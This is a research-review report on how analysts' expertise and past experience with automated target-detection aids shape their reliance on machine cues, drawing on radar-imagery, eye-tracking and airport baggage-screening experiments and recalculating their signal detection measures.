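# How expertise and past automation failures change analysts' reliance on automated detections

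## What expertise and reliance mean, and how they are measured

An imagery analyst searches satellite pictures, drone video, radar returns or other sensor data for things like missile launchers, ships and new construction. Increasingly, software has already drawn boxes around several objects when the analyst opens an image. Each box is a cue, which is a mark or message from software indicating that a target may be present. Some cues, such as a light or a line of text, do not show where the target is. The software that produces cues is a detection aid. Older papers call it automatic target recognition (ATR) in military work, computer-aided detection (CAD) in medicine, or a diagnostic aid.

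Automated detection aids are now common in American intelligence work. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), speaking as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, said there were "millions of detects" a day and 20,000 active users of NGA Maven, the agency's detection programme. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that more than 100,000 people used the Maven Smart System, a broader military platform, by September 2026, about double the number in January. Many of them are probably not imagery analysts. Analysts' habits have changed more slowly than their access, though. *Sensing the Threat*, by Pierson (2026), a former NGA director for analysis, describes analysts who still mostly scan images by hand and treat automation as advisory.

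Whether automated detections help an analyst may depend on the analyst's expertise and past experience with the software. An expert may need the detections less and recognize the wrong ones, or may dismiss correct ones. Someone who has seen the software fail may check it more carefully afterwards, or may stop using it. Researchers have mostly studied these possibilities in other people who work with images or instruments, such as radiologists, airport screeners and pilots, and seldom in imagery analysts. They also use "expertise" and "reliance" to mean quite different things, so this section starts by defining both terms.

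### Four outcomes, and the errors they invite

For a single image that either holds a target or does not, there are four possibilities.

| | Aid gives a cue | Aid gives no cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Target present** | Right cue | Missed target: the analyst may miss it too |
| **Target absent** | False cue: the analyst may report a target that is not there | Correct silence |

Real images are more complicated because one image can contain both a false cue and a missed target. A box mistakenly drawn around a fuel truck may distract the analyst from an unmarked launcher in the trees.

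How much an analyst should trust a cue depends on how rare targets are, as well as on the quality of the software. Suppose an aid marks 77 percent of the images that contain a target and 23 percent of those that don't. If half of all images contain a target, 77 percent of its cues are correct. If only 100 images in 10,000 contain one, the aid marks 77 of those and nearly 2,300 empty images, so only about 3 percent of its cues are correct (its positive predictive value). Of the images it leaves unmarked, 99.7 percent contain no target (its negative predictive value). An analyst who rejected almost every cue from this aid would be foolish in the first setting and sensible in the second. Many laboratory tasks put a target in half the images, but targets are far rarer in a wide-area search for launchers.

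### Compliance, reliance on silence, and their excesses

In general, reliance means letting the aid's output shape a decision. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, split it into two kinds of response. Compliance is answering "target" when the aid gives a cue. Reliance on silence is answering "no target" when the aid gives none. Many papers call this second kind simply "reliance", which causes much confusion. A person can reasonably do a lot of one and little of the other. With the aid above and rare targets, for example, low compliance and high reliance on silence would be about right.

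People adjust to the quality of an aid, but imperfectly. In Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants partly adapted to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to invalid ones until the end. Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display merged them with the information participants were judging. A box drawn on an image is about as merged as a cue can be, so the result may well apply to imagery, though the experiment did not test analysts.

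Three further terms describe reliance that has gone wrong:

- Automation bias is following wrong machine output, or missing what the machine missed, when other available information would have shown the error. Acting on a false cue is an error of commission, and overlooking an unmarked target is an error of omission.
- Complacency is checking an aid's output less than its error rate warrants. It concerns looking and not answering, so an analyst can be complacent all day without a single mistake if the aid happens to make none.
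- Discounting is giving advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. When people do this to machine advice in particular, researchers call it algorithm aversion.

All three depend on a standard for how much checking or weight would have been right. Without that standard, nobody can show that an analyst checks too little or discounts too much. Many studies report how often people followed the aid but don't establish the standard.

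### Sensitivity and criterion

A person can find more targets just by saying "target" more often, so the number found does not by itself show whether an aid has helped. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, therefore separates sensitivity from the criterion. It assumes that each image gives the observer some amount of evidence, more on average when a target is present, and that the observer says "target" when the evidence passes a cut-off. Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is how well the observer separates targets from non-targets, regardless of how willing they are to say "target". The criterion (c) is how much evidence the observer requires before saying "target"; a higher value means a more cautious observer.

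d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

"Hits" is the share of target images that the observer calls "target", and "false alarms" is the share of empty images that the observer calls "target". The function z converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1.

Suppose an analyst works through 100 images with a target and 100 without. Unaided, the analyst says "target" to 80 of the images with a target and 10 of those without, so d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 and c = −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. With an aid, the figures rise to 90 and 20, so d′ = 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12 and c = −½(1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22. The aid has made the analyst less cautious but no better at telling targets from non-targets. The analyst finds ten more targets and raises ten more false alarms. That trade may be worthwhile if misses are serious,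 but the analyst could have made it without the aid.

Medical papers are easy to misread here because "sensitivity" in medicine means the share of diseased cases that readers find. A medical paper would report that sensitivity rose from 80 to 90 percent in this example, even though d′ did not change.

Researchers can also use the criterion to measure compliance, by comparing a person's criterion after a cue with the same person's criterion on unaided images. A lower criterion after a cue indicates compliance, and a higher one when the aid gives no cue indicates reliance on its silence. How often a person answers "target" after a cue is a poor measure, because the person might have seen the target anyway. Without an unaided condition, researchers cannot tell whether the aid influenced people or they merely agreed with it.

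### Five things that studies call expertise

Measured skill, which is task expertise in the strict sense, is how well a person performs the task without the aid, preferably expressed as d′. A skilled observer needs cues less and is more likely to recognise a false one, so skill should reduce compliance with wrong cues. It might increase compliance with correct cues, because the observer can inspect the marked area and confirm what is there.

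Years in the job are easier to record than skill, and many papers use them as a rough stand-in for it. But people can work for a long time without getting feedback or improving, and long experience can affect reliance for reasons other than skill. Pierson describes the target-recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s as brittle, easily upset by weather, lighting and terrain, and argues that this history strengthened a conviction that only humans could interpret complex scenes. A veteran of that period may distrust a 2026 detector because of how a 1995 one performed. Pierson also thinks that analysts whose careers rest on personal judgement have reason to worry about their value if machines examine the scenes first. Workload could instead increase senior analysts' reliance, if they have more to sign off and less time to check it.

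Experience with the aid itself can raise or lower reliance, depending on how the aid performed. After months of correct cues, a person may stop checking, while after one conspicuous failure they may distrust the whole system. A long and mixed record could be more useful, because the person could learn where the software fails, such as in snow or in crowded harbours, and rely on it less only in those conditions.

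Knowledge of AI is another kind of expertise, and a person can have plenty of it with no skill at reading images. Someone who knows that detectors learn from labelled examples will expect them to make errors on unfamiliar terrain or repainted vehicles. They may also take published accuracy figures more seriously than a colleague who thinks the software is a gimmick.

Finally, expertise can be self-assessed. People don't know their own d′, so they have to compare the aid with their own estimate of their skill. Whatever their real ability, those who overrate themselves are likely to discount good advice, and those who underrate themselves are likely to defer too readily.

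These five usually vary together. Practising radiologists differ from students in measured skill, years of experience and self-belief, and often in familiarity with the software as well. If the two groups respond differently to the same cues, the comparison alone cannot show which of these differences was responsible.

### Why novices should gain more from a perfectly used aid

Measured skill has one consequence that follows from arithmetic, before any psychology comes in. Take an aid with a d′ of 1.5, a novice with 1.15 and an expert with 2.29; the two human values come from an experiment on students and professional airport screeners. Suppose that the aid displays a graded score for each image, and that its errors are independent of the human's. The best strategy is then to add the two pieces of evidence, weighting each by its own d′. A target shifts this weighted sum by d′human² + d′aid²,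 while the random spread of the sum is only the square root of that amount. Dividing one by the other gives the best combined sensitivity:

d′combined = √(d′human² + d′aid²)

With the aid, the novice reaches √(1.15² + 1.5²) = 1.89, a gain of 0.74, and the expert reaches √(2.29² + 1.5²) = 2.74, a gain of 0.45. Both use the aid perfectly, but the novice gains more because the formula is Pythagoras's theorem, in which a side of fixed length adds less to the hypotenuse when the other side is longer.

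Most cues are all-or-nothing, with a box that either appears or doesn't. An ideal observer then needs two criteria, a lenient one when there is a cue and a strict one when there isn't. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a psychology article, gives the rule for a task in which misses and false alarms are equally bad. If p is the probability of a target given what the aid has shown, the ideal criterion is the natural logarithm of (1 − p)/p, divided by the observer's own d′. The aid that marked 77 percent of target images and 23 percent of empty ones has a d′ of 1.5. If half the images contain targets, p after a cue is 0.77, and the logarithm is −1.23. The novice should move to a criterion of −1.07 and the expert only to −0.54.

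An expert who behaves ideally shifts the cut-off half as far as an ideal novice does. A researcher who measured only the shift would correctly conclude that the expert complied less, but might also wrongly conclude that the expert discounted the aid.

The rule above also assumes that false reports and misses are equally harmful, which may not hold outside the laboratory. Pierson points out that analysts are personally responsible for judgements that may influence military action. An analyst who expects a false report to do far more harm than a miss should demand more evidence after a cue than the rule prescribes. In an experiment that scored both errors equally, the same habit would look like discounting.

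Then there are shared errors. Human and software look at the same pixels, and haze, camouflage or a good decoy can defeat both. The way agencies build the software may add to the overlap: NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among its aims turning more of its structured observations into training labels and getting more analyst feedback into the models. Software that learns from analysts' labels probably picks up some of their blind spots. A second opinion that repeats the mistakes of the first adds little information. If ρ is the correlation between the two sources' random errors, the best combined value becomes

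d′combined = √[(d′human² + d′aid² − 2ρ · d′human · d′aid) / (1 − ρ²)]

At a correlation of 0.5, the expert's gain falls from 0.45 to 0.04. The novice still gains 0.42, but ends up barely above the 1.5 they would have got by copying the aid.

| Best possible d′ | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 1.15 | 2.29 |
| Graded score, independent errors | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Yes-or-no cue, independent errors | 1.72 | 2.59 |
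| Graded score, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.57 | 2.33 |

The novice gains more in every row with the aid, so a finding that novices benefit more does not by itself show that experts use the aid badly. To show that, a study would have to compare each group with its own ideal. If the aid raised real novices from 1.15 to 1.50 and real experts from 2.29 to 2.50, the novices would gain 0.35 and the experts 0.21, yet with graded scores and independent errors each group would have captured a little under half of the gain available to it. The novices could also have reached 1.50 by copying every answer from the aid, which would have lowered the experts to the same score.

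Several laboratory studies have compared people with an ideal in this way, and people usually do poorly. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) gave participants an aid that was right 93 percent of the time. They compared the participants' scores with the predictions of seven statistical models of joint decision-making, because operators in earlier studies had often fallen short of the best model. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) applied the method to people judging faces with an aid and found highly inefficient teamwork, closest to the predictions of the worst models. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley describes a general tendency to disregard imperfect aids, even when their advice would help.

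None of this work tested imagery analysts, but it suggests that people commonly waste good advice, so an expert's failure to use it fully is hard to interpret on its own. To attribute that failure to expertise, a study would have to show that novices given the same task and aid waste a smaller share of the good advice.

### Attention, complacency and automation bias

People also rely on automated aids too much. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately, and argued that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An analyst with a report due and forty boxed images to clear is in roughly that position, and will focus on the report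 and only glance at the boxes.

Researchers had usually explained automation bias as a decision-making shortcut in weighing evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey partly agreed but argued that the errors also depend on attentional processes like those behind complacency. For example, an analyst might miss the aid's mistake because they never looked at the part of the image that would have exposed it. In their model, the outcome depends on the person, the situation and the automation together, so expertise is only one of several influences.

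According to the review, both novices and experts show complacency and automation bias. Simple practice does not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, though experiments that deliberately expose trainees to an aid's failures test the claim about automation bias more directly.

This refutes the idea that experience makes people immune. It does not show that experts and novices are equally prone, because an effect can be present in both groups and still be twice as large in one. Much of the research on complacency also comes from aviation, where experts monitor instruments and other tasks more than they search images, so the review's conclusion about experts applies to imagery analysts only by analogy.

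## Radar-image analysts given target cues

The experiments closest to an imagery analyst's job use radar images, and two of them tested people who had read such images for the military. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes from along its path, producing images as detailed as those from an antenna far larger than the craft could carry. It works at long range and in any weather.

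SAR images look a bit like grainy black-and-white photographs, but people who read them that way make mistakes. An object's size in the image may not match its real size, distances between objects are distorted, some objects hide others, and bright specks appear on smooth surfaces. Shadows stand out but help little in finding targets. Analysts need a lot of training to read the images correctly.

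### Experts who knew how good the aid was

Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, tested 12 expert synthetic aperture radar (SAR) analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each picture contained 10 to 18 vehicles, a mix of targets and distractors, and the analysts clicked on every vehicle they thought was a target. In three of the six blocks, red rectangles around some of the vehicles simulated the cues of a detection aid. The share of cued vehicles that were real targets was 80 percent in one block, 50 percent in another and 33 percent in the third, and the researchers told the analysts which figure applied. The other three blocks showed mirror images of the same pictures without cues, so that differences in picture difficulty would not distort the comparison. Each block had 12 pictures.

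"Reliability" here means the share of cues that are correct; the paper does not give the share of targets that the aid missed.

| Announced reliability | Hits, without → with aid | False alarms, without → with aid | Criterion (c), without → with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57.6% → 71.0% | 17.7% → 27.3% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| 50% | 69.1% → 68.6% | 23.6% → 23.3% | 0.11 → 0.12 |
| 33% | 65.9% → 52.4% | 25.8% → 20.8% | 0.12 → 0.38 |

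This report calculates the criterion values, which the paper does not give, by putting the paper's average hit and false-alarm rates into the formula for c. With the 80 percent aid, for example, z(0.710) is 0.55 and z(0.273) is −0.60, so c = −½(0.55 − 0.60) = 0.03. Without the aid, c = −½(0.19 − 0.93) = 0.37. The analysts became much less cautious with the good aid and more cautious with the bad one, and the middling aid did not change how cautious they were.

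Setter and colleagues concluded that the aids had changed the analysts' criterion and not their ability to tell targets from distractors (d′). That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests because the published d′ figures contain a mistake. The printed differences for hits and false alarms are the aided score minus the unaided one, but all three d′ differences have the opposite sign. With the 80 percent aid, for example, the columns show d′ rising from 1.58 to 1.79, but the printed difference is −0.208. Either someone subtracted in the wrong order or the column labels are swapped. Recalculating d′ from the average rates doesn't settle which. The results need not match the printed averages of individual scores, but with the 33 percent aid they differ even in direction, falling from 1.06 to 0.87 where the printed columns show a rise. With the 80 percent aid, the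 recalculated d′ barely changes (1.12 to 1.16).

The statistical test was also limited to whether the change in d′ differed among the three aids, and it showed no sign of a difference. It did not test whether having an aid changed d′ at all, and with 12 analysts a real change of 0.2 could easily go undetected. The criterion shift is therefore clear, but the lack of any improvement in sensitivity is only the most likely interpretation.

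A sensible analyst should shift their criterion somewhat after hearing the aid's reliability, because the ideal criterion depends on how likely a cued vehicle is to be a target. For an observer with a d′ of 1.1, the rule for yes-or-no cues puts the ideal criterion for a cued vehicle at −1.26 with the 80 percent aid, 0 with the 50 percent aid and 0.64 with the 33 percent aid. The analysts' criteria fall in the same order, but the sizes are not comparable because the published rates pool cued and uncued vehicles, and a good aid is a reason to be stricter about uncued ones.

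The analysts may also have become more willing to accept unmarked vehicles as targets, which was a mistake. False alarms rose by nearly ten points with the 80 percent aid, and cued distractors alone are unlikely to explain that rise. If the aid cued a fifth of the distractors, the analysts would have had to go from accepting 18 percent of that fifth to accepting 66 percent.

Analysts did worse with the poor aid even though they knew it was poor. If targets and distractors were equally common, they would have judged 70 percent of vehicles correctly with no aid and 66 percent with the 33 percent aid, because the additional targets they rejected outnumbered the false alarms they avoided. The 80 percent aid, though fairly good, would have raised their accuracy only from 70 to 72 percent.

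Setter and colleagues thought that analysts' readiness to shift their criterion could still become useful if the aid gave a separate confidence figure for each vehicle. Analysts would then loosen their criterion only for the most likely targets, which could increase hits without increasing false alarms as much. This seems plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

The experiment also doesn't show how these experts would have reacted to failures they discovered themselves, because they were told each aid's quality. A shift in criterion after hearing "33 percent" shows that experts take a stated figure seriously, which is different from losing trust after noticing the software's errors.

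### What experts did with individual cues

A follow-up study from the same University of Haifa laboratory examines correct and false cues separately. In *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2008) tested 25 people with a background in reading SAR images. Some were serving soldiers and officers, and others were students who had been analysts during their military service. The researchers dropped five people from the main analysis because they performed badly and, despite their background, clearly knew little about SAR targets.

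The remaining 20 analysts worked through 72 images. The targets were a tank and two kinds of armoured troop carrier, and the distractors were a truck and a bulldozer. The simulated aid cued 80 percent of the targets, and 80 percent of its cues were correct. Analysts gained a point for each target they marked and lost one for each distractor. The experiment mainly tested magnifying tools, which made no difference to accuracy. Every block had cues, so we can't tell how these analysts would have done without them.

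The analysts marked 84 percent of the cued targets and about 40 percent of the cued distractors. Setter and colleagues took this as a sign that the analysts were interpreting the images and not just copying the aid, and they clearly did some interpretation of their own. But out of 100 cued vehicles, they accepted 67 of the 80 targets and rejected 12 of the 20 distractors. That makes 79 correct decisions, one fewer than if they had accepted every cue.

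The analysts could distinguish cued targets from cued distractors fairly well (d′ of about 1.25), but they demanded too much evidence before accepting a cue. Their calculated criterion for cued vehicles was −0.37, while the ideal was about −1.11. That ideal assumes analysts should mark any vehicle that is more likely than not to be a target, which matches how the task was scored. At the ideal criterion, they would have accepted 96 percent of the correct cues and 69 percent of the false ones, and been right about 83 percent of the time. These experts therefore discounted the aid, as this report defines the term, although their rejection of false cues could have looked like good judgment. Their stricter criterion lowered their accuracy by only about four percentage points.

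Analysts can improve on the aid by finding targets it missed. Their overall hit rate was about 79 percent, which implies that they found roughly 60 percent of those targets. They also marked some distractors that the aid had not. If targets and distractors were equally common, someone who copied the cues would have scored 60 points per hundred targets, compared with 52 or 53 for the analysts. With about a quarter fewer distractors, the scores would have been nearly equal. In real work, where missing a launcher may matter far more than making a false report, the extra targets found could easily justify the extra false alarms.

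The gap between 84 percent of cued targets and 60 percent of unmarked ones would show reliance on the cues only if the two sets were equally hard to recognise. Eye tracking of nine of the analysts gives some support for reliance. They looked at cued targets for an average of 3.6 seconds and unmarked ones for 2.7, and at cued distractors for 3.3 seconds and unmarked ones for 2.2. The cues drew extra inspection, but the analysts still gave the unmarked vehicles a good deal of attention.

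The analysts never looked at 52 of the vehicles, about 6 percent. Setter and colleagues found no difference in skipping between vehicles cued with red ellipses and unmarked vehicles. If the cues had held the analysts' attention, they would probably have skipped more of the unmarked ones. Analysts also went back to vehicles they had already inspected and rejected, which suggests that they were losing track of where they had looked. They skipped more vehicles when the screen included an extra window of reference pictures. Without eye tracking, researchers could mistake omissions caused by disorganized searching for automation bias.

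The reference window also provides a little evidence of how experience with a tool changes its use. Analysts could click on a vehicle to see a photograph, a radar image and sketches of the type the aid had reported. The five analysts who had already spent about two hours on the main experiment looked at the window for an average of 0.4 seconds, compared with 6.1 seconds for the other four, who had not. The window had not improved anyone's accuracy, so it was reasonable to stop using it.

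### More confident, but no more accurate

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports an earlier US Air Force experiment with 12 American volunteers from organisations at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. They were not analysts, and none had operational experience with radar sensors. Nine had taken part in previous studies with SAR images, so most of them are better described as practised amateurs than as novices.

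The cues came from a real algorithm running on real radar data. Every picture contained a Scud missile launcher, a German truck of similar build and a smaller communications van, and the task was to click on the launcher. At this resolution, the most useful feature for identifying the launcher was its length. Volunteers saw 180 pictures with four cue boxes each and the same 180 without boxes. In a third of the cued pictures, all four boxes sat on trees or other background. In another third, the boxes included the launcher and the truck, and in the remaining third they included all three vehicles. Volunteers could switch the boxes off and could choose an object outside them.

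Overall, the volunteers found the launcher in 79 percent of pictures with or without the cues, and the cues did not make them faster. Their average confidence, however, rose from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale when they had cues. The rise was largest in the most cluttered terrain, from 3.1 to 3.8, where accuracy went from 63 percent to 62. The comparison is fair because the pictures were the same in both conditions. The rise in confidence without a gain in accuracy is the most worrying result of the experiment, because a commander will normally take an analyst's confidence as information about the target.

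See and colleagues then split the cued pictures by what the boxes contained. The table gives the percentage of launchers that the volunteers located.

| Cue boxes | Open ground | Beside a treeline | Scattered trees | All terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all pictures) | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
| Four false cues | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| Launcher and truck cued | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
| All three vehicles cued | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

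When every cue was false, accuracy fell to 71 percent, eight points below the unaided level. The volunteers also took longer, 8.3 seconds compared with 5.5, and needed 14.5 seconds to find the launcher among scattered trees. See and colleagues concluded that an unreliable aid can be worse than none.

This may well be true, but the comparison behind it is unreliable. The unaided figure covers all 180 pictures, while the other rows cover 60 each, grouped by how well the algorithm did. A launcher with a weak radar return tends to be hard for both the algorithm and a person to find, so the pictures with four false cues may have been harder. The open-ground column shows that the sets did differ. Volunteers found every launcher there when all the cues were false, but only 86 percent when all three vehicles had boxes. False cues are unlikely to have helped people while correct ones hurt them. The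 researchers had shown the same pictures without boxes, so they could have compared matching sets, but they published only the overall average.

Another study from the same base makes uneven difficulty even more plausible. *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998) studied how lookalike vehicles affect the detection of mobile missile launchers (TELs), but did not test cues. The ten operators were worse at detecting launchers that were in heavy clutter or appeared head-on or tail-on. Adding up to four cargo trucks to the scene did not reduce sensitivity.

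The published averages don't show whether the cues had no effect on accuracy and the three sets of pictures merely differed in difficulty, or whether correct cues helped about as much as false ones hurt. Either explanation would account for the same 79 percent accuracy with and without cues and a similar spread among the sets.

Earlier experiments reviewed by See and colleagues give the second possibility some support. In a 1986 simulation, crews picked out the right target 67 percent of the time without an aid. With an aid, they did so 93 percent of the time when it gave no false cues, 90 percent when it gave one per picture, and 67 percent when it gave three. Across the studies, people seemed to benefit when the aid found at least 70 percent of targets and gave no more than four false cues per picture. The 1997 algorithm cued only 67 percent of the launchers, with three or four false cues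 each time. That is about the level at which aids stop helping, so analysts who came to distrust such software in the 1990s had some reason to.

A participant's comfort with an aid is not a good guide to its quality. In a 1980 experiment in the same review, people said that more than four false cues per picture distracted them and that too few were disconcerting, but they performed best with only one.

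### Where analysts and novices look

Two papers from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, compare professional analysts with novices, but on images without target cues. In *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues tested eight professional analysts of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, eight colleagues who regularly worked with SAR images but were not analysts (mostly radar engineers), and eight employees who had never used them. Each person searched 20 pairs of images for signs of change on the ground. One image in each pair showed the scene, and the other highlighted differences between two radar passes. Half of the pairs contained a target.

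| | Novices | Engineers and other non-analysts | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 56.9% | 70.0% | 74.4% |
| Time per pair | 22.4 s | 14.5 s | 9.5 s |
| Time to first look at target area | 5.3 s | 3.0 s | 2.1 s |
| Share of fixations on target area | 17.4% | 25.3% | 38.9% |

Novices were barely better than chance, while analysts were usually looking at the right area within about two seconds. Analysts outperformed engineers mostly in speed; the difference in accuracy was too small to be significant in groups of eight. People who know how the radar works may therefore be nearly as good at this task as people who search its images professionally. The three groups did not differ in mental rotation or spatial memory, so the analysts' advantage was not just general visual ability. But analysts were also faster than novices at finding a T among L-like shapes.

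Matzen, Haass and colleagues, in *Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility*, then examined what guided people's eyes, in what appears to be the same group of 24. They used a computer model of early vision to estimate how eye-catching each part of a picture was, from its colour, brightness and edges. For novices, how eye-catching the target area was accounted for 71 percent of the variation between pictures in how much they looked at it. The figure was 52 percent for experienced non-analysts and only 2 percent for analysts, who looked where a target was likely to be. These correlations rest on only ten pictures, but the difference between novices and analysts is very large.

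This suggests one way expertise might matter for cues. A bright box stands out on a grey radar image, so a novice is likely to look straight at it and may keep looking there and miss an unmarked target. An analyst may already be looking at the right place, or may find it easier to leave the box and carry on searching. But cues carry information that shadows mostly do not, and the Haifa analysts spent extra time on cued vehicles, so the ability to ignore a shadow may not transfer to ignoring a false cue.

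None of these cueing experiments gave analysts and novices the same cues. *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality* (Spain, 2009) had 115 participants search simulated SAR images with an imperfect aid, but it compared "expert" and "novice" versions of the aid rather than expert and novice users.

Comparing the Haifa analysts with the Wright-Patterson volunteers would not show how expertise affects the use of cues, because any difference could come from the task. The Haifa analysts sorted many vehicles per picture into targets and distractors, using a simulated aid whose reliability they knew. The Wright-Patterson volunteers looked for a single launcher that was always present, using four boxes from a working algorithm. A proper test would give groups like Sandia's three the same pictures with and without cues, and report each group's results separately for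 correct cues, false cues and unmarked targets.

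## Airport screeners and students using the same detection aid

Baggage screening comes closer to the test that the radar experiments lacked, because researchers have given experts and novices the same images both with and without an aid. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) tested 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students. Participants had 20 seconds to search each greyscale X-ray image of a cabin bag, and had to click on the suspicious object before rejecting the bag. Half of the bags contained a gun or a knife.

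A random half of each group worked with a detection aid. They could switch it off, have it frame the whole bag under the word "Target", or have it frame the suspicious object itself. If the aid found nothing, it displayed "No target".

The aid was right on 75 percent of the bags and always gave a cue when a bag contained a target. Its errors were either false alarms, which were cues on bags with no gun or knife, or miscues, which were cues on a harmless object in a bag that had a real target elsewhere. Participants knew only that the aid might sometimes fail.

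Chavaillaz and colleagues also measured everyone's skill beforehand in a short test without the aid. Screeners had a d′ of 2.60 and students 1.63, and within each group the people who would get the aid were no better than the rest. After the researchers dropped one student for poor performance, each of the four conditions had 15 people.

| | Students, no aid | Students, aid | Screeners, no aid | Screeners, aid |
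|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.15 | 1.49 | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Targets correctly located | 42% | 57% | 74% | 78% |
| Compliance | – | 58% | – | 76% |
| Reliance on silence | – | 88% | – | 96% |

The aid clearly helped students and did little for screeners. The evidence that it helped students more than screeners is stronger for locating the target (p = 0.009) than for d′ (p = 0.060, just above the usual 0.05 threshold).

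The location result is also the better guide to the aid's usefulness, because an analyst who reports a launcher in the wrong building has not found it. Someone who accepted a miscue answered "target" about a bag that did contain one, so d′ counted the answer as a hit even though they had clicked on the wrong object, such as a hairdryer. The aided students' average d′ and c imply that they answered "target" for 67 percent of the bags with a target, but they located only 57 percent of the targets.

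It is less certain that the screeners gained nothing. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, compared d′ with other measures, including one called d_a, which allows the evidence to vary more between target bags than between empty ones:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] · [z(hits) − s · z(false alarms)]

When s = 1, d_a equals d′. According to Sterchi's doctoral thesis, *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage* (2019), the results consistently favoured d_a with s at about 0.6. The choice of measure matters because the aid made both groups less cautious, and a measure that doesn't account for this correctly will give the wrong gain. Recalculated from the group averages, d_a rises from 2.01 to 2.18 for the screeners and from 0.81 to 1.30 for the students. The students still gain more, by about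 the same margin as before, but the screeners now gain a little too.

### Skill or deference?

Screeners agreed with the aid more often than students did, both when it gave a cue and when it gave none, although Chavaillaz and colleagues had expected novices to follow it more. The researchers suggested that screeners used the aid to confirm their own decisions, while students based their decisions on it. They also thought that screeners had judged the aid's quality better, since the screeners' compliance rate of 76 percent was close to the aid's 75 percent reliability.

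But some of that agreement would have happened without the aid, and more of it among screeners than among students. We can estimate from the unaided scores how often each group would have agreed with the aid even if they had ignored it.

The formulas z(hits) = d′/2 − c and z(false alarms) = −d′/2 − c convert d′ and c back into hit and false alarm rates. For unaided screeners, the z-scores are 0.715 and −1.575, or 76 percent hits and 6 percent false alarms. For unaided students, they are −0.055 and −1.205, or 48 percent hits and 11 percent false alarms.

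The share of cued bags that held a target depends on the mix of failures. The most likely reading of the paper seems to be that false alarms and miscues were equally common. If so, of every 100 bags, the aid cued all 50 that held a target, 12.5 of them in the wrong place, and another 12.5 that held none. Thus 50 of the 62.5 cued bags, or 80 percent, held a target.

A screener who ignored every cue would then have appeared to comply with 62 percent of them (0.80 × 76 + 0.20 × 6), and a student with 41 percent (0.80 × 48 + 0.20 × 11). Bags without a cue never held a target, so the screener would have agreed with the aid on 94 percent of those bags and the student on 89 percent.

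| | Students | Screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance if they ignored the aid | 41% | 62% |
| Actual compliance | 58% | 76% |
| Agreement with silence if they ignored the aid | 89% | 94% |
| Actual agreement with silence | 88% | 96% |

Skill alone would produce a gap of about 21 points in compliance between screeners and students, and the actual gap was 18. If anything, the cues influenced students slightly more, raising their compliance 17 points above the level estimated from skill alone, compared with 14 points for screeners. When the aid gave no cue, students agreed with it about as often as they would have without the aid, even though it was never wrong in those cases.

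The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed mix of failures. Skill would account for a gap of 17 points if every failure had been a false alarm, and 28 points if every failure had been a miscue. The estimate assumes that cued bags were as difficult as others of their kind. It also assumes that the screeners in the compliance figures were typical, but they may not have been, because Chavaillaz and colleagues left out three of the 15 screeners with the aid, who had kept it switched off throughout. The compliance rate therefore excludes refusal to use the aid, which is arguably the strongest form of discounting in the experiment.

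The compliance figures aren't evidence that screeners used the aid to confirm and students used it to decide, though that may still be true. Students who trusted the aid more complied with it more (a correlation of 0.56), while screeners showed no such link (−0.06), which fits the researchers' interpretation. But those correlations come from 15 students and 12 screeners, and nobody asked the participants how they had used the aid.

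### How much of the help each group wasted

The same scores allow a rough comparison with ideal use. An ideal user would clear every bag the aid did not cue. A cued bag has an 80 percent chance of containing a target, so the rule for yes-or-no cues gives a criterion of −1.21 for students and −0.61 for screeners. The table shows the share of bags each group would judge correctly under ideal use and the share it actually judged correctly.

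| Correct "target" or "no target" answers | Students | Screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 68.2% | 85.3% |
| With the aid | 76.2% | 87.5% |
| Copying the aid on every bag | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Ideal use of the aid | 88.9% | 94.3% |

The students gained the most from the aid but still did much worse than if they had copied it. They located 57 percent of the targets, whereas clicking on whatever the aid framed would have located 75 percent. The screeners did no better than if they had copied the aid, though they were skilled enough to do better.

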